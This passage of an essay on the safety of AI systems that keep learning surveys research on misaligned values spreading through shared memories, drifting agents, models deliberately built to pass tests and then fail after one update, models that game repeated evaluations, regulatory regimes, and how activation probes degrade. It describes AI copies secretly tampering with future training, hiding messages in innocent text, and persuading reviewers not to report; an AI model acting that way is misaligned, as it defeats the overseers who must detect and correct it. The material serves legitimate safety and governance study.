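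Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that dangerous values may be unusually good at spreading because, unlike a copy that only wants to finish today's task, a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to make future copies share its aims. Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AIs. It leaves a note about this in a memory bank that people can't read, later copies build on the note, and the objection eventually becomes a motive for secretly tampering with the training of future models. In 2022, an AI Safety Camp team made a related argument about power-seeking among agents that imitate one another, in *Machines vs memes part 3*.

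Mallen calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example. The closest example so far involves human help. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Adele Lopez's account of chatbot characters that persuaded users to post prompts online, which others could use to bring up the same character.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* thought that text memories were unlikely to carry misaligned values. The commenter argued that as long as the weights stay fixed, a well-trained model will keep its original character when it reads a note, and that even a determined search would probably not find a note that turned a current model into a schemer. The commenter thought the notes that spread would more likely encourage sloppy work or cheating on tasks. The reply was that work done after release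 has lasting effects, so a model has more reason to think about the long term than it did in training. The commenter accepted that other kinds of memory might be more dangerous.

People can also check readable memories, and delete them if a copy starts to behave badly. If a review caught 99% of dangerous changes before they reached the shared store, the 63% chance in the example would fall to about 1%. That figure assumes the copies aren't trying to get past the review. Mallen warns that they could hide messages in innocent-looking text, and that an AI asked to review the memory might be persuaded by what it read not to report the problem. Text is also easy to copy, so an AI whose whole character was in a few files could reproduce that character elsewhere without stealing any weights.

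Training a copy on another copy's output is riskier than putting that output in its context window. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, which a reviewer could have read without finding anything about owls. They then trained another copy of the original model on the numbers, and the share of its answers that named the owl as its favorite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, and putting the numbers in a model's context window did not produce it.

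Copies of one AGI would share an origin and learn by changing their weights. The argument that fixed weights keep a model's character stable would not apply to them, and a check of their written messages could miss what the copies learned from them. An operator could at least keep the copies from training directly on one another's output and have people test each lesson on a spare copy before the rest received it. These precautions would slow the sharing, and a lesson that seemed harmless in one copy might still have a different effect on another that had spent a year in a different job.

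## Testing a system that will be different tomorrow

Trying a lesson on a spare copy is informative only if the other copies are like it. Testing before release similarly depends on people using the same system that the testers examined.

Test results apply to a frozen model until its next update, but a model that keeps learning soon becomes a different one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that passes a test for refusing to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals and say, many of them truthfully, that they are security professionals. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction will refuse less and less often, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, its test scores may no longer describe how it behaves.

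*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that testers could try to supply the missing experience in advance by giving an agent an artificial memory as large as the one it would build up in use. It would be much harder to imitate how events in a real memory affect one another, where a lesson from March changes what the agent does in April and therefore what it learns in May.

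### How a test result expires

Suppose a learning system has a 0.1% chance each day of changing in some unacceptable way, and that such changes never undo themselves. If it passes a perfect test today, the chance that it has failed by day $n$ is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

This is about 3% after 30 days and 31% after a year. An operator with 1,000 copies that learn independently should expect about 30 failures in the first month.

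Retesting is only a partial fix. If the operator tests every copy monthly and replaces the ones that fail, about 15 bad copies will still be running on an average day, because a copy that goes wrong runs for an average of about two weeks before its next test. To keep each copy's risk of going wrong between tests below 1%, the operator would have to test every ten days, or run about 36,500 full evaluations a year.

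The 0.1% figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to get. To be 95% confident that the daily risk is no higher than 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 days of operation without a failure, for example from 100 copies running for a month. The estimate would hold only if the copies failed independently, real use resembled the test month, and the risk stayed the same from day to day.

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives every piece of test evidence a validity period. People review the evidence when that period ends, or sooner if something the evidence depends on changes. This seems sensible for a frozen model, but a continual learner's weights change with every update, and the evidence depends on those weights, so every update would trigger another review.

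### Drift in today's agents

Experiments with language-model agents suggest that the risk changes from day to day. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a memory of completed harmless tasks without changing their weights. All seven then carried out harmful requests more often on each of three sets of tests. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

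The study also tested household agents every 20 steps as their memories grew. Harmful actions rose sharply at first and then leveled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. A release test is even less useful under this pattern than under a constant daily risk, because much of the change comes soon after the test.

Zhao and colleagues think that memories of finished tasks make an agent more likely to finish the next one, whatever it is. Longer prompts alone did not explain the result. In a version of the experiment with a growing memory, GPT-4o's rate on the web tasks was 51%, compared with 38% for an equally long prompt without the memory. But part of the rise reflects better skills. In up to 39% of the newly unsafe household cases the researchers inspected, the memory had mainly corrected formatting errors that used to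 stop the agent from completing the task. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar decline when the weights did change. They trained two small models for 200 steps on coding problems the models wrote themselves and tested them every ten steps. Safety scores fell gradually throughout. In another experiment, a large coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of storing lessons from ordinary programming work.

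### Models built to pass and then fail

Testing would be easier if testers could tell in advance which systems were likely to drift. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testers can't always tell this from a system's answers, no matter how many questions they ask.

The proof starts with a set $O$ of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input and an unacceptable answer to it. A model is aligned, in this limited sense, if it never gives a forbidden answer. Now train it for one step on some dataset $V$:

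$$\theta_+ = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; V)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ is the error on $V$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The model is robust to $V$ if it still gives no forbidden answer after the step, whatever the value of $\alpha$. According to the theorem, for any choice of $O$ and $V$, a model can be aligned without being robust, and no test limited to inputs and outputs can certify that it is robust.

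Two networks that behave identically now can behave differently after the same training step. For example, a network with two weights and output $w_2 w_1 x$ computes $y = x$ both when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$ and when $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 10$, so no test of its outputs can distinguish the two versions. Suppose we train each version for one step, with learning rate $\alpha = 0.1$ and squared error, on the example that an input of 1 should give 1.1. Each weight increases by 0.01 times the other weight. The first version's weights become $(1.01, 1.01)$, and it computes about $1.02x$. The second version's weights become $(0.2, 10.001)$, and it computes about $2x$.

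Bakman and colleagues do this with the last layer of a larger network. They write the layer as a product of two matrices, $W_2 W_1$, and replace these with $W_2 A^{-1}$ and $A W_1$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. The product stays the same, so every answer does too, but the next training step has a different effect. They show that for any forbidden pair, some choice of $A$ makes the network give the forbidden answer after one step. The proof covers a single step on squared error, with the rest of the network held fixed. It assumes that the network gets something wrong on $V$, since otherwise the step would change nothing, and it needs a few further conditions to rule out coincidences, such as a forbidden input that the step cannot affect. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide grows in proportion to the layer's width.

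Whoever builds the dangerous version has to choose $A$ for a particular update. The theorem therefore shows that every update would make some network fail, but not that any one network would fail after every update, or that such networks are common. It also assumes that testers see only the model's answers. Testers with access to the weights could copy the model, apply the expected update and test the result, although a lifelong learner's future updates are mostly unknown.

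To find out whether real language models could behave this way, the researchers trained two small ones, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, to minimize

$$L(\theta; \text{good}) + L(\theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta; \text{harmless}); \text{bad})$$

The term before the plus sign favors good answers from the current model, and the term after it favors bad answers from the model as it would be after one training step of size $\eta$ on harmless data, here 32 everyday instructions and responses from the public Alpaca dataset. The table gives scores before and after that step for ordinary models and for the "fragile" models trained this way.

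| Test | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama | Ordinary Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, AdvBench | 0.975 → 0.973 | 0.954 → 0.085 | 0.852 → 0.809 | 0.948 → 0.044 |
| Safe answers, Aegis2.0 | 0.970 → 0.970 | 0.929 → 0.543 | 0.960 → 0.954 | 0.954 → 0.542 |
| Safe answers, HarmfulQA | 0.966 → 0.965 | 0.947 → 0.427 | 0.974 → 0.964 | 0.975 → 0.460 |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 0.588 → 0.582 | 0.549 → 0.062 | 0.635 → 0.672 | 0.614 → 0.126 |
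| Correct answers, Natural Questions | 0.490 → 0.488 | 0.469 → 0.134 | 0.420 → 0.411 | 0.385 → 0.190 |
| Private facts revealed | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.125 → 0.150 | 0.000 → 1.000 |

The researchers trained separate fragile models for safety, honesty and privacy. They measured honesty by correct answers to trivia questions, because the fragile models had learned to give deliberately false answers after the update. Before the update, the fragile models looked about as good as the ordinary ones, and fragile Mistral looked better on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions.

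The trigger also worked with 32 different examples from Alpaca and mostly worked with another set of everyday instructions. It largely failed when the update used school math problems, after which fragile Llama still gave safe answers to 92% of the AdvBench instructions. When the researchers made the step ten times smaller, their method no longer produced a model that passed before the update and failed after it.

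Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such models arise by accident. Their results for ordinary models are mildly reassuring, since one harmless update of any of the four kinds did little damage. Normal training doesn't take into account how a model will behave after its next update, so it has no particular tendency to produce models that a single harmless update can badly damage, but it also does nothing to prevent them. Deliberate sabotage seems a more likely cause, for example by a developer who wants to get a model past a regulator. The researchers think milder versions, in which many harmless updates gradually do the damage, may occur naturally. That would matter more for a lifelong learner, which might go through millions of updates.

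### Mapping and forecasting change

When a program learns a few narrow tasks in sequence, researchers test it after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) imagines half the world's adults having an assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Nobody could run today's expensive safety tests on each of those assistants, let alone repeat them after every update.

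Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how learning systems change over time. A system's internal state $z_{s,t}$, after turn $t$ of session $s$, contains far too many numbers to interpret, so they summarize it as a behavioral profile, $b_{s,t}$. The profile lists the system's capabilities, such as how far ahead it can plan, and its propensities, such as how often it refuses or tells the truth. Psychologists similarly describe people by their traits rather than by everything that has happened to them. The profile leaves out the tools the system can use and the particular facts it has learned, such as a customer's password, although both can affect what it does.

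A profile can cover only the traits someone chose to measure. Developers who rewarded one model for a "nerdy" personality found that it began mentioning goblins more often, a change that few test suites would have checked for.

Evaluators would start by mapping the profiles that experience can produce. They would put many copies of a system through long simulated histories in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. They could write some histories themselves, let simulated users react to the system in others, and sometimes let the system choose its own tasks. At intervals they would pause learning and measure each copy's profile. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) calls for the same tests for robots, including changes to the robot's body.

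The evaluators would then use these histories to train a forecasting program. Given a system's current state and the inputs it is about to receive, the program would estimate

$$P(b_{s,t+h} \in U \mid z_{s,t},\ \text{upcoming inputs})$$

where $U$ is the set of unacceptable profiles and $h$ is how far ahead the forecast looks. If the probability got too high, the operator could step in before the system reached $U$. In the expiry example, every copy had the same 0.1% daily risk. A good forecaster would pick out the few copies whose risk was much higher, and the operator could test those first.

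Some developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see how they might go wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but object that these tests don't cover what a particular copy later experiences. They would also keep today's output filters, which can still catch plainly harmful text but might miss a new ability or detect it too late. They answer the objection that users already assemble agents no developer has tested by arguing that such agents also learn, at least within a session, and need the same kind of evaluation.

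Forecasting is at a very early stage. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) trained a simple program to judge whether an edit to an agent's instruction files made the agent more or less inclined to seek sensitive data. It got the direction right for 91.2% of 68 edits, compared with 63.2% for keyword rules and 100% for GPT-5.4. The researchers had written each edit to point clearly one way, and they scored the program against judgments of the text, without checking what the agents then did. The program also assesses changes that have already happened, which is easier than predicting new ones.

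### Why the forecasts might fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues take two warnings from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change under fixed rules. One is that a system can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example, because meteorologists know the equations well but can't measure the air precisely enough to forecast far ahead. Suppose the gap between two nearly identical learners doubles every day. If evaluators know a learner's state to one part in a thousand, the error in their prediction will be as large as the state itself after about ten days, since $2^{10}$ is about 1,000. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would give them only about ten more days.

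The other warning concerns attractors, which are conditions that a system settles into and tends not to leave. The assistant that always writes the kind of report it values more has two attractors, permanent candor and permanent flattery, and early chance events determine which one a copy ends up in. Sandbox testing can miss an attractor. If one history in a thousand leads to a disastrous attractor, there is a 74% chance that 300 independent sandbox runs will all miss it.

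Evaluators can demonstrate either problem with very few runs, but they could rule it out only by knowing how the system behaves in every situation. Randomness in the learning does not reliably help. User reactions don't either, because they might steady the system or push it further into a bad habit. An attacker could also search for inputs that make forecasts fail.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that general-purpose learners may never be predictable enough, but they want evidence from today's systems before drawing that conclusion. They also suggest designing learners that are easier to forecast, for example by limiting how much experience a system accumulates or pausing its learning when forecasts become unreliable. Another suggestion is a contractive update rule, under which the same experience brings different states closer together. The random-drift model of separate copies had this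 property when a shared reward function pulled each value 5% of the way back every day.

Contraction makes a system forget what it learned earlier. Under that 5% pull, only about 1% of a one-time lesson is left after 90 days. This might be acceptable or even welcome for values, but a system whose knowledge faded that fast could hardly found a new science. Designers of a brain-like AGI might try to make only the learned values contract, but changes in its world model could still alter what those values referred to.

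### When the system learns from its tests

Frequent testing creates a problem because a system that learns from everything will also learn from its tests. Chan warns that a model given the same evaluations repeatedly may adapt to them, especially if the results feed back into its training. The system could then get better at passing while its behavior elsewhere stayed the same or got worse. It could learn this habit without realizing that it was being tested.

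Evaluators can prevent a system from learning from a test by testing a copy with its learning switched off and then deleting the copy. But the results can still affect which systems the operator keeps. Suppose that each month 1% of copies change for the worse in a way the test detects, and 0.1% in a way it misses. If the operator replaces every copy that fails, detectable faults never build up, but hidden ones reach about 3.5% of copies after three years. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments with population-based training, where selection encouraged behavior that the learning rule was not supposed to produce.

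Using new questions for each test would make it harder for the system to adapt to the test, but a change in the score might then only reflect the change in questions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists the same difficulty as an open problem for AI judges that keep learning alongside the systems they grade.

Chan calls for tests that are cheap and fast enough to run often without teaching the model to pass them. One possibility is metamorphic testing, which checks that a system treats equivalent cases alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. This holds even if the laws change, so testers don't need an up-to-date list of right answers. They can also generate new pairs of cases easily. But a consistently dishonest system would pass, and Chan does not expect such methods to be enough.

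### Whether a frozen system is safer

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that because the world keeps changing, freezing a system does not make it safer, even though these difficulties seem to favor frozen systems. Sometimes the system causes the change, as when a recommender alters what its users like. Conditions also change on their own as seasons pass and machines wear out, and people change their minds about what they want the system to do. In a complicated enough world, there will always be situations that training did not cover. A frozen system gets worse at its job until somebody notices and retrains it.

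Research on evaluation supports their argument. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) points out that the data an AI system encounters in use rarely stays similar to the data it was tested on, and that evidence about AI can go out of date in months or even weeks. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that users change their behavior in response to a system and find new uses for it.

Behdin and colleagues cite two commercial successes. Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type, learns from whether they accept its suggestions and gets a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. It now shows 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders began learning in use in 2021 and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft tested it by alternating between old and new matching policies in live service.

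Test results for a frozen system also become outdated, but only because its inputs change. A learning system's responses to those inputs change too. If a frozen model does something terrible, investigators can rerun it on the same input to study the failure, and one correction will work for every copy. A learning system may no longer be in the state that caused the failure, unless someone saved a snapshot.

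The commercial results also measure revenue and accepted suggestions, which those systems learned to increase. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that still receive a reward signal people can trust. That condition is reasonable for matching drivers with riders, but for brain-like AGI, getting such a signal is much of the problem. The flattering assistant and Cursor's other product, Composer, both learned bad habits from flawed rewards.

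Developers can take a middle course between freezing a system and letting it learn without pause by retraining it on a schedule and testing every version before release. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of learning but complain that people decide when and how the system changes. That human control is a large part of the method's appeal for safety. They also advise operators to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner misbehaves. A fallback is useful mainly because it doesn't change after people have tested it.

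Zhao and colleagues came closest to comparing frozen and learning systems directly. Their seven models were safer without accumulated experience on all three sets of tests. However, the tests were the same before and after, while the case against freezing depends on the world changing. A fairer trial would run frozen and learning copies side by side in real use for months, perhaps with Lyft's method of switching between them, and count harmful actions as well as revenue.

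## How the law approves products that keep learning

Lyft and Cursor don't need a regulator's permission to let their software learn while in use. The maker of a heart monitor or an autopilot does, because regulators approve those products before sale and have traditionally approved one fixed design. Some laws now let an approved product keep changing, usually only if its maker describes the changes in advance. The makers of a brain-like AGI would struggle to do that, since nobody could list every goal it might develop.

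### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Software that retrained itself every week might need a new application each time. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again.

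FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe each change the maker intends to make and assess the benefits and risks of the changes. The plan should also set out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing each new version against pass marks chosen in advance, and delivering it to users. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

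According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the planned changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, such as better accuracy for a particular group of patients. The maker also states whether the changes happen automatically, whether they apply to every device or vary from place to place, and how often they may happen. A change that isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's criteria needs a new application.

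Suppose a company sells software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient is deteriorating. Its plan might allow monthly retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still catches at least 95% of emergencies. If a new version catches only 93%, the company can't release it under the plan. If a new version also recommends drug doses, the company has to apply for approval again, even if the recommendations are good.

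Small losses can add up if the maker compares each version only with the one before. If every version only had to come within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could all pass while detection fell from 95% to 85%, much as Murder-Gandhi loses his pacifism one pill at a time. A fixed pass mark prevents this. US law has a similar safeguard for companies that seek clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the company must compare its own device with the version the FDA originally authorized, before any changes under the plan.

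The guidance covers "continuous learning", in which software makes the changes automatically. But in November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. Plans of any kind are still uncommon. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports 43 plans among 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, 12 of 86 authorizations mentioned one, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). Having a plan doesn't mean a device learns in use, because a plan can also cover updates that engineers make by hand.

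A change control plan suits a device with one job and a measurable error rate. An AGI's makers might write a plan that limited the outcome but not the changes, for example by requiring the AGI to keep passing a set of honesty tests whatever it learned. Such a plan would hardly be specific or limited, and it would protect people only as well as the tests measured honesty.

### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

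The European Union's AI Act defines AI broadly enough to include systems that adapt after release. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. These need a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, and another after any "substantial modification". According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this currently means a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

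The law makes an exception for systems that keep learning. In the 2024 wording on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

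That gives providers a reason to set wide limits. CERRE describes a retailer that screens job applicants with an AI system and regularly retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications. The retraining may slightly change how well the system works for different demographic groups, and whether this requires a new assessment depends partly on what the first one anticipated. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it sets its own limits and will often be the first to judge whether the system has crossed them.

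A planned change to one system can also cause trouble in others that rely on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses AI to estimate the risk of each operation. A second system uses these estimates to advise on anesthetic doses, and a third uses them to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems haven't changed, but the risk scores they receive no longer mean what they did when those systems were tested. Something similar could happen inside a brain-like AGI if its world model improved in ways that left its old values attached to the wrong things.

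Another provision, described on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to eliminate "or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence a learning system's future inputs. Cursor's Composer, which in effect filtered its own training data, might fall under this rule if it were a high-risk system. For an AGI, the rule is more useful than a list of permitted changes because a provider can look for feedback loops without knowing which values they will affect. But it covers only one cause of value drift, and the meaning of "as far as possible" is very much open to dispute.

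These rules are law, but providers don't have to follow them yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the deadline is now August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, notes that high-risk systems on the market before the relevant deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030. A provider could perhaps argue that a learning system's design stays the same when only its weights change. If regulators accepted this, a system could become very different without losing its exemption.

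The Act would fit a brain-like AGI badly for a more basic reason. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline to compare a changed system with. An autonomous system might also start doing high-risk work, such as ranking job applicants, without anyone deciding to use it for that. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

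### Aviation

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to aircraft, because the Act leaves them mostly to aviation safety law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is stricter than the Act. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that learn offline and are frozen by the time the agency approves them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI and deals with the learned kind first.

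Adaptive flight control is technically possible. In the 2000s, NASA test pilots flew a modified F-15 research aircraft with a neural network that adjusted to simulated damage in flight. But approval for airliners depends on every aircraft of a type matching the approved design, and autopilots that learned separately would soon differ. An airline can still benefit from experience if the manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet, trains a new version on the ground and gets it approved.

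This approach would prevent an AGI's values from drifting between approvals, but only by freezing the AGI while it was in use. If Byrnes is right that the most capable systems have to keep learning, companies would be under strong pressure to get the rule relaxed.

### Rules that attach to a model, a release or a company

Laws on advanced AI often decide which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend expects this to work less well once models learn from their users. He explains that the amount of training before release would be a weaker guide to what a model can do later, and that there could be at least as many different models as users.

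The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Later learning can be important long before it adds much to this total. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 100 billion weights, 6,000 short examples containing 2 million tokens would take

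$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{6} = 1.2 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, roughly one eight-millionth of the threshold. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples to produce broad misalignment in GPT-4o. The Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, so the threshold is not the only way to bring a model under the rules, but somebody would have to notice what the model had become.

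Rules tied to release have the same problem. Wilf-Townsend imagines a model that passes an audit of whether it can help people make biological weapons, then gains dangerous knowledge while working in a university lab. Some legal scholars would rather regulate companies than individual models, since a company's safety practices outlast any one product. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning weakens this approach too, because important changes could happen after the model has left the company's control.

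It could also be hard to decide who should pay for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software firm adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but probably didn't know how to prevent it, while the developer, who had the expertise, no longer controlled the model.

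The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives a partial answer for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective, and the directive's preamble says a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes. This liability can cover a change in values that nobody predicted, because the court judges the product after the harm. It gives manufacturers a reason to be careful, but it protects the public much less against disasters too large for any company to pay for. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to property, so it might not help the insurance agent's clients.

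Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for regulators to monitor each user's copy of a model, which would raise serious privacy concerns, or to control how developers let their models change. For a brain-like AGI, the second option could mean approving the reward function and learning rules, which regulators could read and which stay the same unless somebody edits them. But the AGI's later goals would also depend on its surroundings, so approving the reward function and learning rules would not amount to approving those goals.

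### Licensing people who keep learning

When societies license doctors, they already approve general intelligences that never stop learning. A new doctor passes exams and works under supervision before practicing on her own, but she doesn't have to list everything she will learn over the next forty years. A medical board can take away her license if she turns out to be dangerous.

The FDA is considering something similar for generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on a competency-based approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a device would be tested on benchmarks and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. The FDA's paper also cites proposals for licensing exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation.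 *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the agency asks for comments on 26 questions.

Licensing a person doesn't require predicting how they will change, which is the main reason to consider it for an AGI. However, licensing exams mostly test knowledge and skill. A medical exam doesn't need to check whether candidates enjoy other people's pain, because very few do. Examiners of an AGI could not assume that it had ordinary human motives.

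Periodic checks have a similar limitation. European airlines normally test their pilots every six months. Andreas Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in 2015, killing all 150 people on board, had passed his checks, and examiners had rated his flying above standard. He was severely mentally ill and hid it from his employer. A test of flying skill would not detect such an illness or a change in values, different as the two are. Europe has since required psychological assessments for new airline pilots, as well as peer support programs.

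British doctors have to renew their right to practice every five years, using annual appraisals and feedback from patients and colleagues. This is closer to examining character, but it can still fail. A public inquiry estimated that Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered about 250 patients. He was popular with his patients, so their feedback might well have helped him. He was also convicted in 1976 of forging prescriptions, and the regulator let him keep practicing.

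Early behavior provides some warning of later misconduct. Maxine Papadakis and colleagues (2005) compared 235 American doctors whom medical boards had disciplined with 469 who had not been disciplined. Of the disciplined doctors, 39% had records of unprofessional behavior in medical school, compared with 19% of the others. That is evidence for a probation period, but most of the disciplined doctors had no such record as students.

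These failures are tolerable partly because they are rare and one doctor or pilot can do only limited harm. A brain-like AGI might also change much faster than people do. If it thought a thousand times as fast as a person, it would need a check about every four and a half hours to match a pilot's schedule, and about every two days to match a British doctor's. If a thousand copies learned separately, each would need its own license, as each doctor does.

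Revoking a license could be easier with an AI than with a person in one respect, because the operator could restore an earlier snapshot of the AI and keep most of its skills. But revocation works on doctors because hospitals, pharmacies and the police enforce it, and most doctors would rather comply than go to prison. An AGI might not fear punishment, and if it had become more powerful than the authorities, they could not enforce the revocation.

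## Which oversight methods still work when the weights keep changing

Somebody would have to notice that an AGI had changed before the authorities could revoke its license. Developers test today's language models before release, read their internal activity, run automatic monitors, keep dangerous material out of the training data and restore earlier versions when something goes wrong. Most of these methods rely on the weights staying fixed. On a system that keeps learning, some would need constant repair and others would largely stop working.

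### Probes and feature dictionaries

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, its temporary internal activity. To make one, researchers run a few hundred labeled examples through the model, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the activations in one layer as a list of numbers, $x$. They then choose weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

$$w \cdot x + b$$

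is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Probes are cheap, and they can detect things that a model doesn't report. But a fixed probe reads only one direction in the activations, so it works only as long as the model keeps representing harmfulness along roughly that direction.

Fine-tuning often breaks this assumption. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models with about 2 and 7 billion weights, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Compressing the weights did almost no damage. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, and in about 14% it ended up below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Across all the updates, probes for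 personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming.

Tsatsos (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model that had learned from another model's answers. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUC never fell by more than 0.015 and sometimes rose. This is largely because a 30° turn leaves 87% (cos 30°) of the separation along the old direction.

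The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained on the same collection of prompts that Duan used for the most durable probes. Part of what lasted was also superficial, since Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of a set of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Even on the shared prompts, durability depends on the model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), the AUC of ordinary probes fell by about 0.08 to 0.10 when researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model to refuse requests.

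These experiments compare one version of a model with the next, but a lifelong learner would go through many versions. Suppose each month of experience turns the direction by another 30°, each time toward something unrelated to the earlier turns. After $n$ months, $0.87^n$ of the separation would remain along the original direction, which is about half after five months and a quarter after ten.

Real changes may be smaller. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to play 30 personas. Probes fitted afterward pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a similarity of about 0.97, where 1 is identical. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) follows a training run through 13 checkpoints and reports that the change was gradual and mostly involved about ten internal features, mainly near the model's output. That is encouraging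 for a system that learns its values from reward. But a brain-like AGI's lifetime would be far longer than one training run, and it would also be rebuilding its world model.

Feature dictionaries are meant to show much more of what a model is doing. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once, and people can often label each feature by what it responds to. The labels are useful only while the features keep their meanings. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small model on 2,000 examples of logical inference and compared its activity on the same texts before and after. In a late layer, the similarity was 0.96 for the raw activations but only 0.56 for the dictionary features. A feature is active only above a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can switch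 many features on or off.

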